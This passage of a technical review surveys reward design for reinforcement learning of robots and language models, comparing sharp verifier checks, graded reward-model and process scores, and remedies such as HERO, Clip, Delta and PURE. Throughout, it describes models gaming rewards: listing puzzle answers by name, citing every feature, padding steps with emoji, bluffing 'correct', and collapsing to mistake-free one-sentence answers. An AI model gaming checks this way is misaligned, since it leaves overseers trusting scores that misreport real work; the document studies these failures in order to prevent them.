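The sigmoid helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues think it helps mainly by making returns easier for a critic to predict, and GRPO has no critic. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, probably matters too, because it scales small differences in reward back up, undoing the sigmoid's flattening.

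A bound also limits each reward but not their sum. The hand's smooth term never exceeds 1, but hovering was still worth 90 because the hand received that reward at every step.

### Thresholds met by accident

An agent can meet a sharp condition through exploration noise alone, without learning the behavior. While Bora was training a simulated humanoid to lift one foot, the measured foot height was 61–69% of its target. When Bora switched off the exploration noise, the robot did not lift its foot at all.

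The noise was about 40° at the ankles, compared with 6° at the hips. It tipped the foot onto its toes, which raised the foot's centre of mass while it was still carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. More data would not have revealed the mistake, because the average converges to what the noisy robot does.

The foot height was a logged statistic and not part of the reward, so the robot was not reward hacking. If the same measurement had been in the reward, training could have favored keeping the noise. Action noise also lets an agent learn from a step reward, so a designer can't simply remove it. Bora instead counted foot height only when the foot pressed on the ground with less than 1 newton, and evaluated the policy with the noise off. The stricter condition is equally sharp, but noise can't easily satisfy it.

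### A check that accepts the wrong answer

With language models, false positives can come from what the check leaves out. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles in which they had to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so it also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name without explaining why they go east.

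To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and tested each answer again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a real rule, so they counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the simple test and failed the renamed one.

They ran this test on 1,000 puzzles per model. Several models trained with verifiers produced shortcuts, while models trained without them produced none. OpenAI's models are only presumed to have been trained with verifiers. GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts, and the small GPT-5 Nano produced 368, about three-quarters of the total for all models. Two of the three versions of OLMo, an open model trained with verifiers, produced none. The third, which had the same set-up as one of those two but longer reinforcement learning, produced 13.

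A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and one with the renaming test. In the run trained with the simple verifier, the rewards under both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The simple reward then kept climbing while the renamed one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale that went up to 10. In the run trained with the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero. This was one run of each kind on one type of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the verifier. Both verifiers are equally sharp, so the sharpness of the reward neither caused nor prevented the cheating.

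Shortcuts were also far more common on hard puzzles, with 458 in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. One reason may be that GRPO gives its largest advantage to an answer that is the only one in its group to pass. On a puzzle that the model almost never solves without a shortcut, that answer may well be a shortcut, and training then reinforces it as strongly as it would a rare real solution.

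### Padding a graded verifier

A verifier can also give partial credit but leave out part of what makes an answer good. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward they could compute exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data. The language model has to state the decision and cite the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could work out which features were relevant to each decision. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant features that the model cites).

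They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against the exact reward and against several faulty versions. One version tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to fix the decision. Another measured only recall. The starting model had a true reward of 0.731. The results below are for one or two training runs each:

| Training reward | True reward at the end | Features cited, start to end |
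|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Decision only (pass or fail) | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

Models trained on sufficiency or recall learned to cite nearly everything. If three features matter and the model cites eight that include them, recall is perfect and precision is 3/8, so the true score is 0.55, but the faulty verifiers still give the maximum score. In one run, the sufficiency verifier's score was 0.940 at the end, although the true reward had fallen to 0.667.

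Arunkumar and colleagues call such verifiers optimistic because they score answers too high on average. Random errors reduced the true reward just as much, but in those runs the verifier's score was below the true reward. An engineer monitoring that score would have noticed a problem, whereas the optimistic verifiers' scores indicated success.

The pass/fail reward was soon always 1 because nearly every answer contained the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. This model didn't learn to cheat, but it didn't learn to give better reasons either.

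The table supports a limited version of the argument against smooth terms. The model learned to pad its answers under two graded rewards, but the exact reward is also graded and worked best. Only the exact reward deducted points for irrelevant features. A graded term is much safer when anything that could inflate the score is also penalized.

In a second implementation, training on the sufficiency verifier again lowered the true reward in all ten runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the reward fell by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

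### Finding the flaw before the model does

Researchers disagree about how much false positives matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, reinforcement learning tolerates false positives, and any cheating comes from the model's earlier training. In the other, reinforcement learning amplifies cheating. The results above suggest that the effect of false positives depends on the kind of error. Random errors favour no particular behaviour, so they mainly weaken the signal. Training can exploit an error only if the same kind of answer triggers it every time.

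Watching the reward during training won't show which kind of error a verifier makes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training does not help detect wrongly accepted answers, because it contains only the verifier's own verdicts. Someone has to check some of the answers independently, and the paper derives conditions under which corrections from these checks reduce reward hacking and improve correctness.

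Looking for errors before training takes fewer resources than finding them later. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each of their verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations. The pass/fail verifier did no better than chance (50.4% errors), and the sufficiency verifier was wrong 20.8% of the time. Three measurements together predicted which kind of failure would follow: this error rate, whether the verifier overrated or underrated answers, and how often its reward became constant in a short trial run.

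### Bluffing

Some answers can't be fully checked. For example, tests can show that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what a model learns when a reward has to treat failing a check differently from passing one.

In one task, the model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b without a check. The model can therefore bluff on a buggy function by answering "correct", which always earns b. If it instead answers "buggy" and has probability p of giving a failing input, its expected reward is p · r.

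Suppose a GRPO group contains n answers, of which k are bluffs and n − k are honest attempts. Without division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n · (b − p·r)

honest attempt: k/n · (p·r − b)

Bluffing becomes more common if its reward, b, is larger than p·r, the expected reward for an honest attempt, and less common if it is smaller. The same comparison between a small certain reward and a large uncertain one applied to the brick-stacking arm. For honesty to become more common in a code model with p = 0.735, an honest success would have to earn more than 1.36 times as much reward as a bluff.

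Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, using small language models on code, logic problems and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time when it could bluff. No run with p·r/b above 1 ended in collapse. Below 1, most runs collapsed, but some just under the threshold recovered because the model got better at finding valid evidence and p rose during training.

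An experiment to test this explanation replaced the checker with a lottery that paid r at random, with the same probability as the starting model's success rate. The expected reward started out the same, but the model gained nothing by improving. In nine matched pairs of runs on the logic problems below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a real checker, two collapsed, five ended at least 60% honest, and two ended in between.

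Raising r is not a complete solution, because the model also has to recognise correct programs. When p·r/b was 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, there was no such loss at the end.

A model can also get the sure reward by saying "I don't know". In the school mathematics condition, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer lost λ and an abstention earned 0. Answering and abstaining therefore have the same expected reward when λ = p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. For a model that is right 70% of the time, this threshold is about 2.3. With a larger penalty, the model may learn to abstain on problems it could solve.

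The models that collapsed on the logic problems could still tell the cases apart. Training had changed their answers more than it had changed this ability. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before training, still ranked a random pair of cases correctly 92–99% of the time afterwards.

A plain pass/fail check is the special case of this reward in which r equals b, because a real solution and an accepted exploit receive the same amount. The ratio is then p, which can't exceed 1. Once an exploit that always works is common in a model's answers, the honest approach is at a disadvantage on every problem that the model sometimes fails. It is therefore especially important to remove exploits from the check before the model finds them.

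### What the theory adds

Skalse and colleagues showed that a proxy reward is rarely unhackable across all stochastic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem more exactly. Unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same return, the proxy is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, but a sharp term and a smooth term almost never rank all policies identically.

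The robot hand shows why. Suppose the true reward is the smooth term and the proxy is a sharp term that pays 1 within 15 cm. Compare a policy that always stops at 14 cm with one that hits the target half the time and stops at 16 cm otherwise:

| Policy | True reward (smooth) | Proxy (sharp) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 14 cm | 0.80 | 1 |
| Half at 0 cm, half at 16 cm | 0.88 | 0.5 |

The proxy never ranks two distances in the wrong order, though it gives some different distances the same reward. It still ranks these two policies in the wrong order, because its differences in reward between distances don't match those of the true reward. The definition is symmetrical, so the same example shows that a smooth proxy for a sharp true reward can also be hacked.

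Under this strict definition, a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two particular rooms is unhackable, although it ignores the third, but a reward for only one room is hackable because it is higher for cleaning that room than for cleaning the other two.

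*Correlated Proxies* by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan uses the more forgiving test of whether the optimised policy ends up worse than a base policy. The definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025), so it covers only proxies that a designer might reasonably choose. The requirement gives little protection. In the flawed reward model example, score and quality have a correlation of 0.998 over ordinary answers, but a policy that maximises the score always gives the flawed answer, which has a quality of 0, while the base policy averages 2.5.

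A reward that a weaker agent does not hack may still be hacked by a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote flawed rewards for nine settings in 2022 and saw hacking in five of them, according to Skalse and colleagues. More capable agents exploited the flaws more, and sometimes the true reward abruptly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The OLMo model that began to use shortcuts only after longer training fits this pattern. An engineer who finds no hacking should therefore test again after making the model stronger or training it longer.

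### Can a smooth term reduce cheating?

Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison suggests that a smooth term could make cheating less attractive. It could help the agent learn the honest solution, which raises p, the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. It could also reward honest attempts directly. Suppose an exploit always earns 1 from a pass/fail check and an honest attempt succeeds 70% of the time. Honest attempts then earn more overall if the smooth term gives them, on average, more than 0.3 above what it gives exploits. This advantage disappears if the exploit also collects the smooth term, for instance by padding.

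The brick-stacking experiments come closest to showing this effect. With rewards only for reaching and grasping, the arm learned to grasp but got no further. Popov and colleagues added two smooth terms, one for approaching the first brick and one that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards the stacking position. With these terms, holding the brick still was no longer the most rewarding thing an unskilled arm could do, and the arm learned the full task.

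Changing where episodes start can achieve this without a smooth term. Popov and colleagues also started episodes at points along a successful attempt, so the arm often began close to finishing. It then learned to stack reliably in every run with only the sharp reward.

For language models, the evidence is less direct. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward that paid only for answers with valid evidence, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward that had made the original model bluff. In three runs, the model with the earlier training ended 78–82% honest, while the original model, trained on the second reward from the start, ended 20–47% honest. Getting better at the honest solution first protected the model, but the reward that produced this improvement was sharp.

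Other results point the opposite way, suggesting that skill can make exploits as well as honest solutions easier to find. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave one model more preparation before reinforcement learning, the loss from the sufficiency verifier grew from 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. When Helff and colleagues let GPT-5 Mini reason for longer, it solved 44% of the hardest puzzles instead of 8%, but its shortcuts rose from 0 to 84.

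Some developers already add a graded score to a verifier for this purpose. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier projects that supplement the check with a reward model or with a second language model that judges whether the answer does what the user wanted. This penalises the exploit instead of making the honest solution easier, and it requires running another model throughout training. None of the experiments above directly tested whether making the honest solution easier reduces exploits. That would require training the same model against a verifier with a known flaw, with and without a smooth term for honest progress, and counting the exploits.

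## Correctness checks combined with graded scores in language-model training

In language-model training, the sharp term is usually a verifier. If the correct answer is 117, an answer of 118 gets 0, the same score as nonsense. The smooth term is usually a reward model or a process reward model. Its score rises gradually as answers improve, but only to the extent that the scoring network can distinguish good answers from bad ones. The robot hand's distance term didn't have this weakness because it was measured.

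A graded score can separate answers that the verifier treats alike. It can also give some credit to correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejects. Whether it helps depends on how much reward a model can gain from the score's mistakes.

### What each kind of judge gets wrong

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several verifiers and a reward model on 750 answers to 250 maths problems that are hard to check automatically. The correct answer to one of these problems is a list of ten numbers. One rule-based checker rejected an answer that contained all ten because it listed them as two sets of five.

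Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that get accepted:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 97.5% | 10.1% |
| Math-Verify, a checking library | 96.1% | 38.6% |
| Checker built into verl, a training framework | 100% | 68.4% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 67.7% | 91.7% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 78.5% | 62.4% |

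These rates imply that about 51 of every 100 answers were correct. Math-Verify accepted about 20 of the correct answers and one wrong answer. The reward model at its low threshold accepted about 47 correct answers and 22 wrong ones.

Raising the threshold doesn't make the reward model a good verifier. At a threshold of 7, it still accepts many wrong answers and identifies fewer correct ones than verl's checker does. It may be more useful for ranking answers than for deciding which are correct.

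### Keeping right and wrong answers apart

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization), lets the verifier decide which range an answer's reward falls in and the reward model decide where in that range. Let s be an answer's reward-model score. For each question, HERO first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, separately for the answers marked wrong and the answers marked right:

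u = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

The reward is then

−α + 2αu if the verifier marks the answer wrong

1 − β + 2βu if the verifier marks the answer right

Wrong answers therefore earn between −α and α, and right answers between 1 − β and 1 + β. Take four answers to one question, with α = β = 0.05. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages, including the division by the standard deviation:

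| Answer | Verdict | Model score | HERO reward | Advantage, HERO | Advantage, verifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 2 | −0.05 | −1.09 | −1 |
| B | wrong | 6 | 0.05 | −0.90 | −1 |
| C | right | 4 | 0.95 | +0.90 | +1 |
| D | right | 9 | 1.05 | +1.09 | +1 |

The reward model scores B higher than C, but B still receives a much lower reward because it is wrong. The graded score changes each advantage by only about a tenth.

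The two ranges stay separate only if the best wrong answer earns less than the worst right one, which requires α < 1 − β, or α + β < 1. The paper allows α and β to be as large as 1, which can break this condition. At α = β = 0.6, for example, B would earn 0.6 and C 0.4. In the experiments, α and β were between 0.05 and 0.2, well within the limit.

The narrow ranges also limit how far HERO can correct the verifier. If B is correct but the verifier has misread its format, B earns at most 0.05 while an accepted answer earns at least 0.95, so training still pushes the model away from B.

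### When every answer is marked wrong

If the verifier rejects every answer in the group, its verdicts provide no training signal, but HERO still ranks the answers. For example, with α = 0.05, four wrong answers that the reward model scores 2, 4, 5 and 6 receive rewards of −0.05, 0, 0.025 and 0.05.

How strongly these rewards affect the model depends on how the training code computes advantages:

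| Model score | Reward | Advantage, mean subtracted | Advantage, also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.056 | −1.52 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.006 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.025 | +0.019 | +0.51 |
| 6 | 0.05 | +0.044 | +1.18 |

Without the division, the update is about a tenth as strong as in the mixed group above, but with it the update is just as strong, whatever the value of α. The update then depends on the reward model alone, and nothing checks whether the wrong answer it scores highest is any better than the others. The overall spread of the scores has no effect either, because scores of 2.00, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.04 would give the same rewards.

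The paper does not state whether HERO divides by the standard deviation. It cites GRPO, whose standard form does. But another part of HERO would then be pointless. HERO multiplies every reward for a question by a weight

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ_u − σ̄)))

where σ_u is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that question and σ̄ is a running average of it. Questions on which the scores differ a lot get more weight. The main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for w, and the appendix gives 0.4 to 3.

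All the answers to a question share the same weight, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The main runs also had no drift penalty or randomness bonus, either of which could have made the weight matter. Yet removing the weighting lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 60.8% on easily checked problems, and from 73.2% to 69.4% on a set of hard-to-check ones. The training code may have left out the division or applied the weight after it, or the difference could be chance.

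Anyone who copies the method should settle this detail first, since it decides how much power the reward model has in all-wrong groups.

### What HERO gained

Tao and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and briefly fine-tuned it on its own correct answers. They then trained it with each reward on 2,000 problems, sampling eight answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy on four easily checked tests and two hard-to-check ones, on which GPT-4o compared the answers with the reference solutions:

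| Training problems | Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | – | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Verifier only | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

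HERO did best in every row, but its lead was largest when the training problems were easy to check. On hard-to-check training problems, where a graded score ought to be most useful, it beat the reward model alone by only 2 to 3 points. Tao and colleagues explain that the verifier rarely accepts any answer to these problems, which weakens HERO's signal. Their selection method may also have contributed. They chose problems on which a generated answer had failed the checker, but some of those answers must have been wrong, so the set probably mixes problems that are hard to check with problems that are hard to solve.

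The gains were also smaller with a second model, OctoThinker-8B. After training on easily checked problems, it scored 32.6% on the hard-to-check tests with HERO, 30.3% with the verifier and 28.7% with the reward model. HERO did worse than the verifier on one of those two tests.

Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking wrong answers. On HardVerify-Math, the 250-problem set used to compare the judges, accuracy was 62.2% without graded scores, 65.2% with them for right answers only, 68.4% with them for wrong answers only, and 73.2% with them for both. This fits the idea that HERO helps by letting the model learn from groups in which every answer fails.

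HERO uses the reward model to rank answers with the same verdict from the verifier, such as better and worse wrong answers, but nobody tested that ranking directly. Tao and colleagues checked how often the reward model scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, a distinction the verifier already makes. The reward model did so 92% of the time in the median group, but was close to guessing in about one group in seven.

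### Adding the two rewards together

Tao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the verifier's verdict and the reward model's score. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verdict, accuracy on HardVerify-Math was 60.2%, 61.4% and 60.4%. The verifier alone reached 61.0%, so the sum helped very little. On the easily checked tests, the best weighted sum scored 58.7% and the verifier alone scored 58.3%.

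The four-answer example suggests why. With equal weights, wrong answer B earns 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, and right answer C earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. The reward model's scores cover a much wider range than the verifier's, so they can outvote it. (The paper does not mention rescaling the scores before adding them.)

Training can also push the scores far beyond their original range. When the reward model supplied the only reward and the problems were hard to check, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 math problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to nearly zero. On easily checked problems, the same reward model caused no collapse. HERO's rescaling prevents the score from growing without limit, because the best answer in a range always gets the same reward.

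A sum can work if the graded part is small and bounded. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO and the reward

correctness + format + 0.1 × reasoning score

The reasoning score comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that compares pairs of answers. Kwok and colleagues standardise it within each group of 16 answers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two standardised values in a group of n can differ by at most √(2n), or 5.7 for n = 16. Multiplying the scores by 0.1 reduces this maximum difference to 0.57. If a correct answer earns 1 for correctness, a wrong answer in the same format therefore always gets a lower total, as in HERO.

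Averaged over three runs, the model needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy, a modest improvement. That figure excludes the compute used by the judge, which has to make around 30 comparisons per question even in the least compute-intensive version of the tournament described. Those comparisons may use more compute than the shorter training saves.

Getting rid of ties in the judge's grades can also introduce wrong preferences. A language model that grades on a scale of 1 to 5 often gives two answers the same grade. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, which almost never produces a tie. In 100 repeated comparisons of one correct and one incorrect solution to a database task, the ordinary judge preferred the correct one 12 times and tied 88 times. With averaging and a 20-point scale, the judge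 preferred the correct one 77 times and the incorrect one 23 times. In group-relative training, a wrong preference reinforces the worse answer, whereas a tie provides no training signal, so finer scores are only worth using if they are right much more often than not.

Kwok and colleagues used a stricter combination for a robot policy, adding a progress score to the task reward at every step, but by default only in episodes that succeeded. With the score, the policy needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach the same success rate, and it finished at 76% instead of 69%. Hovering near the goal without succeeding earns no progress reward, but the score also can't help a policy find its first success.

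### Paying for each step of an answer

Unlike a reward model that scores an answer once, a process reward model scores every step, and the scores add up. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned a score p between 0 and 1 from a process reward model.

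The language model learned to write more and more steps. One answer began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and continued with steps of a single word or an emoji, which still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2 each, 25 of these useless steps earn as much as the 5 points for being correct. The whole answer earned 146, so correctness hardly affected the total.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

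reward for step k = min(p_k − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and an emoji that scores 0.2 loses 0.7, so extra steps can no longer raise the total. This is the same method as subtracting 1 from the robot hand's smooth term, and it has a similar side effect, since a model can avoid penalties by writing fewer steps.

*Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next one. The last step earns no process reward, and the step before it keeps its full score:

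reward for step k = p_k − p_(k+1)

Suppose an answer has five steps and the first four score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The other scores cancel, so padding can't raise the total.

This can change which policy is best, unlike potential-based shaping, which it resembles. The model chooses its own first step, and a first step that scores 1 instead of 0 adds as much expected reward as a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of a correct answer.

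Delta on its own also leaves a small incentive to keep writing. PPO evaluates each step by the reward from that point on, which under Delta is the step's own score plus any reward for correctness. The final step has no process score, so when the model is ready to finish, writing one more harmless step with a score of 0.2 earns 0.2 more from that point on than finishing. The extra step also lowers the previous step's reward by 0.2, but PPO doesn't count that loss against the extra step because it falls on an earlier one. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive, because no step then has a positive score.

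The results on the MATH test set were as follows. In the first column the model always picks its most likely next token, and in the second it samples:

| Reward | Most likely tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus a score for the whole answer | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus process scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus process scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
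| Plus process scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus process scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The remedies prevented a severe failure, but adding the process scores then improved results by only about one point over correctness alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on other Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Clip and Delta together gave a further improvement in all but one case.

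The score for the whole answer made no difference. Gao and colleagues had trained the reward model that produced it to predict whether an answer was correct, which the verifier already determines. Tao and colleagues gained more from a similar combination, but they used group-relative training, in which a graded score can provide a training signal for groups that would otherwise have none. PPO doesn't depend on groups in this way.

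### Judging an answer by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing itself. Their process reward model can give negative scores. Suppose it scores four steps 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5, where the third step contains a mistake. The return from each step onwards is:

| Step | Score | Return as a sum | Return as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
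| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (mistake) | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the return is a sum of step scores, the opening steps get a high return even though they led to a mistake. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way learned to write safe introductory reasoning and never solve the problem. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum score instead. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero.

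They implement this without changing the rest of the training code, by multiplying each score by a weight

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. The weighted scores add up to the smooth minimum described earlier for tokamak rewards, with α = −1/T.

Training with the sum of the process rewards collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum, process rewards alone matched the accuracy of training with a verifier in about 30% as many steps. Adding a small share of verifier rewards (10%) worked best, so even a method designed to make process rewards safe benefited from some correctness checks. The best model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% over five maths benchmarks.

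Scoring an answer by its lowest-scoring step favors answers with very few steps, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw models collapse to answers with one step or none, and they changed how they compute the baseline in the advantage to counter this. They also found that the verifier accepted some long, highly repetitive answers as correct, which could ruin a model within five updates.

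### Training on process scores alone

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a model can go wrong without a verifier. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, using only the scores of a process reward model.

With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the reward, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never went above 3–4%. When the answers to a new set of problems were rephrased without changing the mathematics, their average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's answers scored 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy barely changed.

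The low accuracy is weaker evidence than the rising score, because these problems are so hard for a model of this size that training with a verifier might also have achieved little. Tiwari and colleagues report no such run for comparison.

Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward, because this process reward model detects the first mistake in a solution. The score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy dropped to zero. The trained model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mistakes. Cheng and colleagues found the same loophole when they used the minimum as a reward.

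The Qwen reward model had looked robust in another test. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, and the same string also worked on solutions to new problems. The search failed against the Qwen model because the lowest step score determines the solution's score, and added text cannot undo a bad step. A policy in training can more easily avoid the low score by leaving the step out. Resistance to such attacks is therefore poor evidence that a reward model is safe to train on.

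A simpler test did indicate that the Qwen model, acting as judge, hardly used the question and so couldn't tell whether the solution answered it. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and left only the solution, the model's score fell by just 0.07 on average.

According to Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's developers list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) cites the risk of reward hacking, and also says that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and their correctness is hard to judge. It adds that retraining a learned reward model takes extra computing and complicates training. The results above support the developers' caution about using process scores alone, but they don't rule out using a small, bounded process score alongside a verifier.

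### Partial credit for software tests

When a language model writes programs, a designer can base the reward on the fraction of tests passed, which gives a graded score without training a reward model. This score can't drift as a learned one can, but it can still reward the wrong behaviour.

Suppose GRPO compares eight programs on a problem with 20 tests. Seven are genuine attempts that crash and pass no tests. The eighth prints memorised answers to four example tests and earns 0.2. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as it would get if it were the only correct program in the group. Under an all-or-nothing reward, all eight advantages would be zero, which is better than reinforcing memorisation.

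DeepCoder, an open coding model that Agentica and Together AI released in 2025, uses an all-or-nothing reward. Its developers argue that partial credit encourages a model to print the answers to public tests or to settle for passing the easy cases. But with an all-or-nothing reward, a program with one small bug scores no higher than an empty file.

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used a continuous reward for repairing real software. The reward is a score between 0 and 1 for how similar the text of the model's change is to the change the project's programmers made, or −1 if the output has the wrong format. This avoids running the software, which can be slow and difficult to set up. They found that this reward worked better than rewarding only exact matches, but that is a fairly weak baseline, because there are usually many ways to fix a bug and only one of them counts as an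 exact match.

Text similarity also has the weakness of Clay and colleagues' edit-distance reward. A change with one wrong character may score 0.99 even though it breaks the program, while a correct fix written differently from the reference may score low. The fraction of tests passed at least measures what the program does.

A compromise would be to give a reward of 1 for passing every test and at most 0.1 for passing some of them. Like HERO, this scores partial solutions well below complete ones, but it limits the effect of partial credit only if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If it does, the program that memorised four answers would again get an advantage of +2.65.

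### Penalties for length and format

A length limit is another place where a sharp rule can cause trouble. If training cuts off every answer at a fixed length and marks it wrong, sound reasoning that runs slightly too long gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, replaced this cliff with a slope. For an answer of L tokens, the penalty is

0 if L is at most 16,384

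−(L − 16,384)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480

−1 if L is greater

An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Before the length penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. After it, a correct answer scores between 0 and 1 and a wrong one between −2 and −1, so a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one.

A length penalty could still cause trouble when all the answers in a group are wrong, because they would differ only in length and training would reward the model for giving up early. *DAPO* avoids this by discarding groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, and sampling more questions to replace them. HERO keeps such groups and uses the reward model to rank the answers. Discarding them wastes the computation that produced them, but it ensures that length and reward-model scores never affect an update without a difference in correctness to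 weigh against them.

A length penalty does not reliably prevent padding. Gao and colleagues tested a fixed penalty per step on solutions they had padded artificially, and the padded solutions could still earn more reward than the correct original. For example, if a repeated step scores 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1, each repetition still adds 0.8 to the total. Averaging the scores over the length of the answer didn't reliably solve the problem either. Clip and Delta work better because they remove the reward for extra steps instead of only reducing it.

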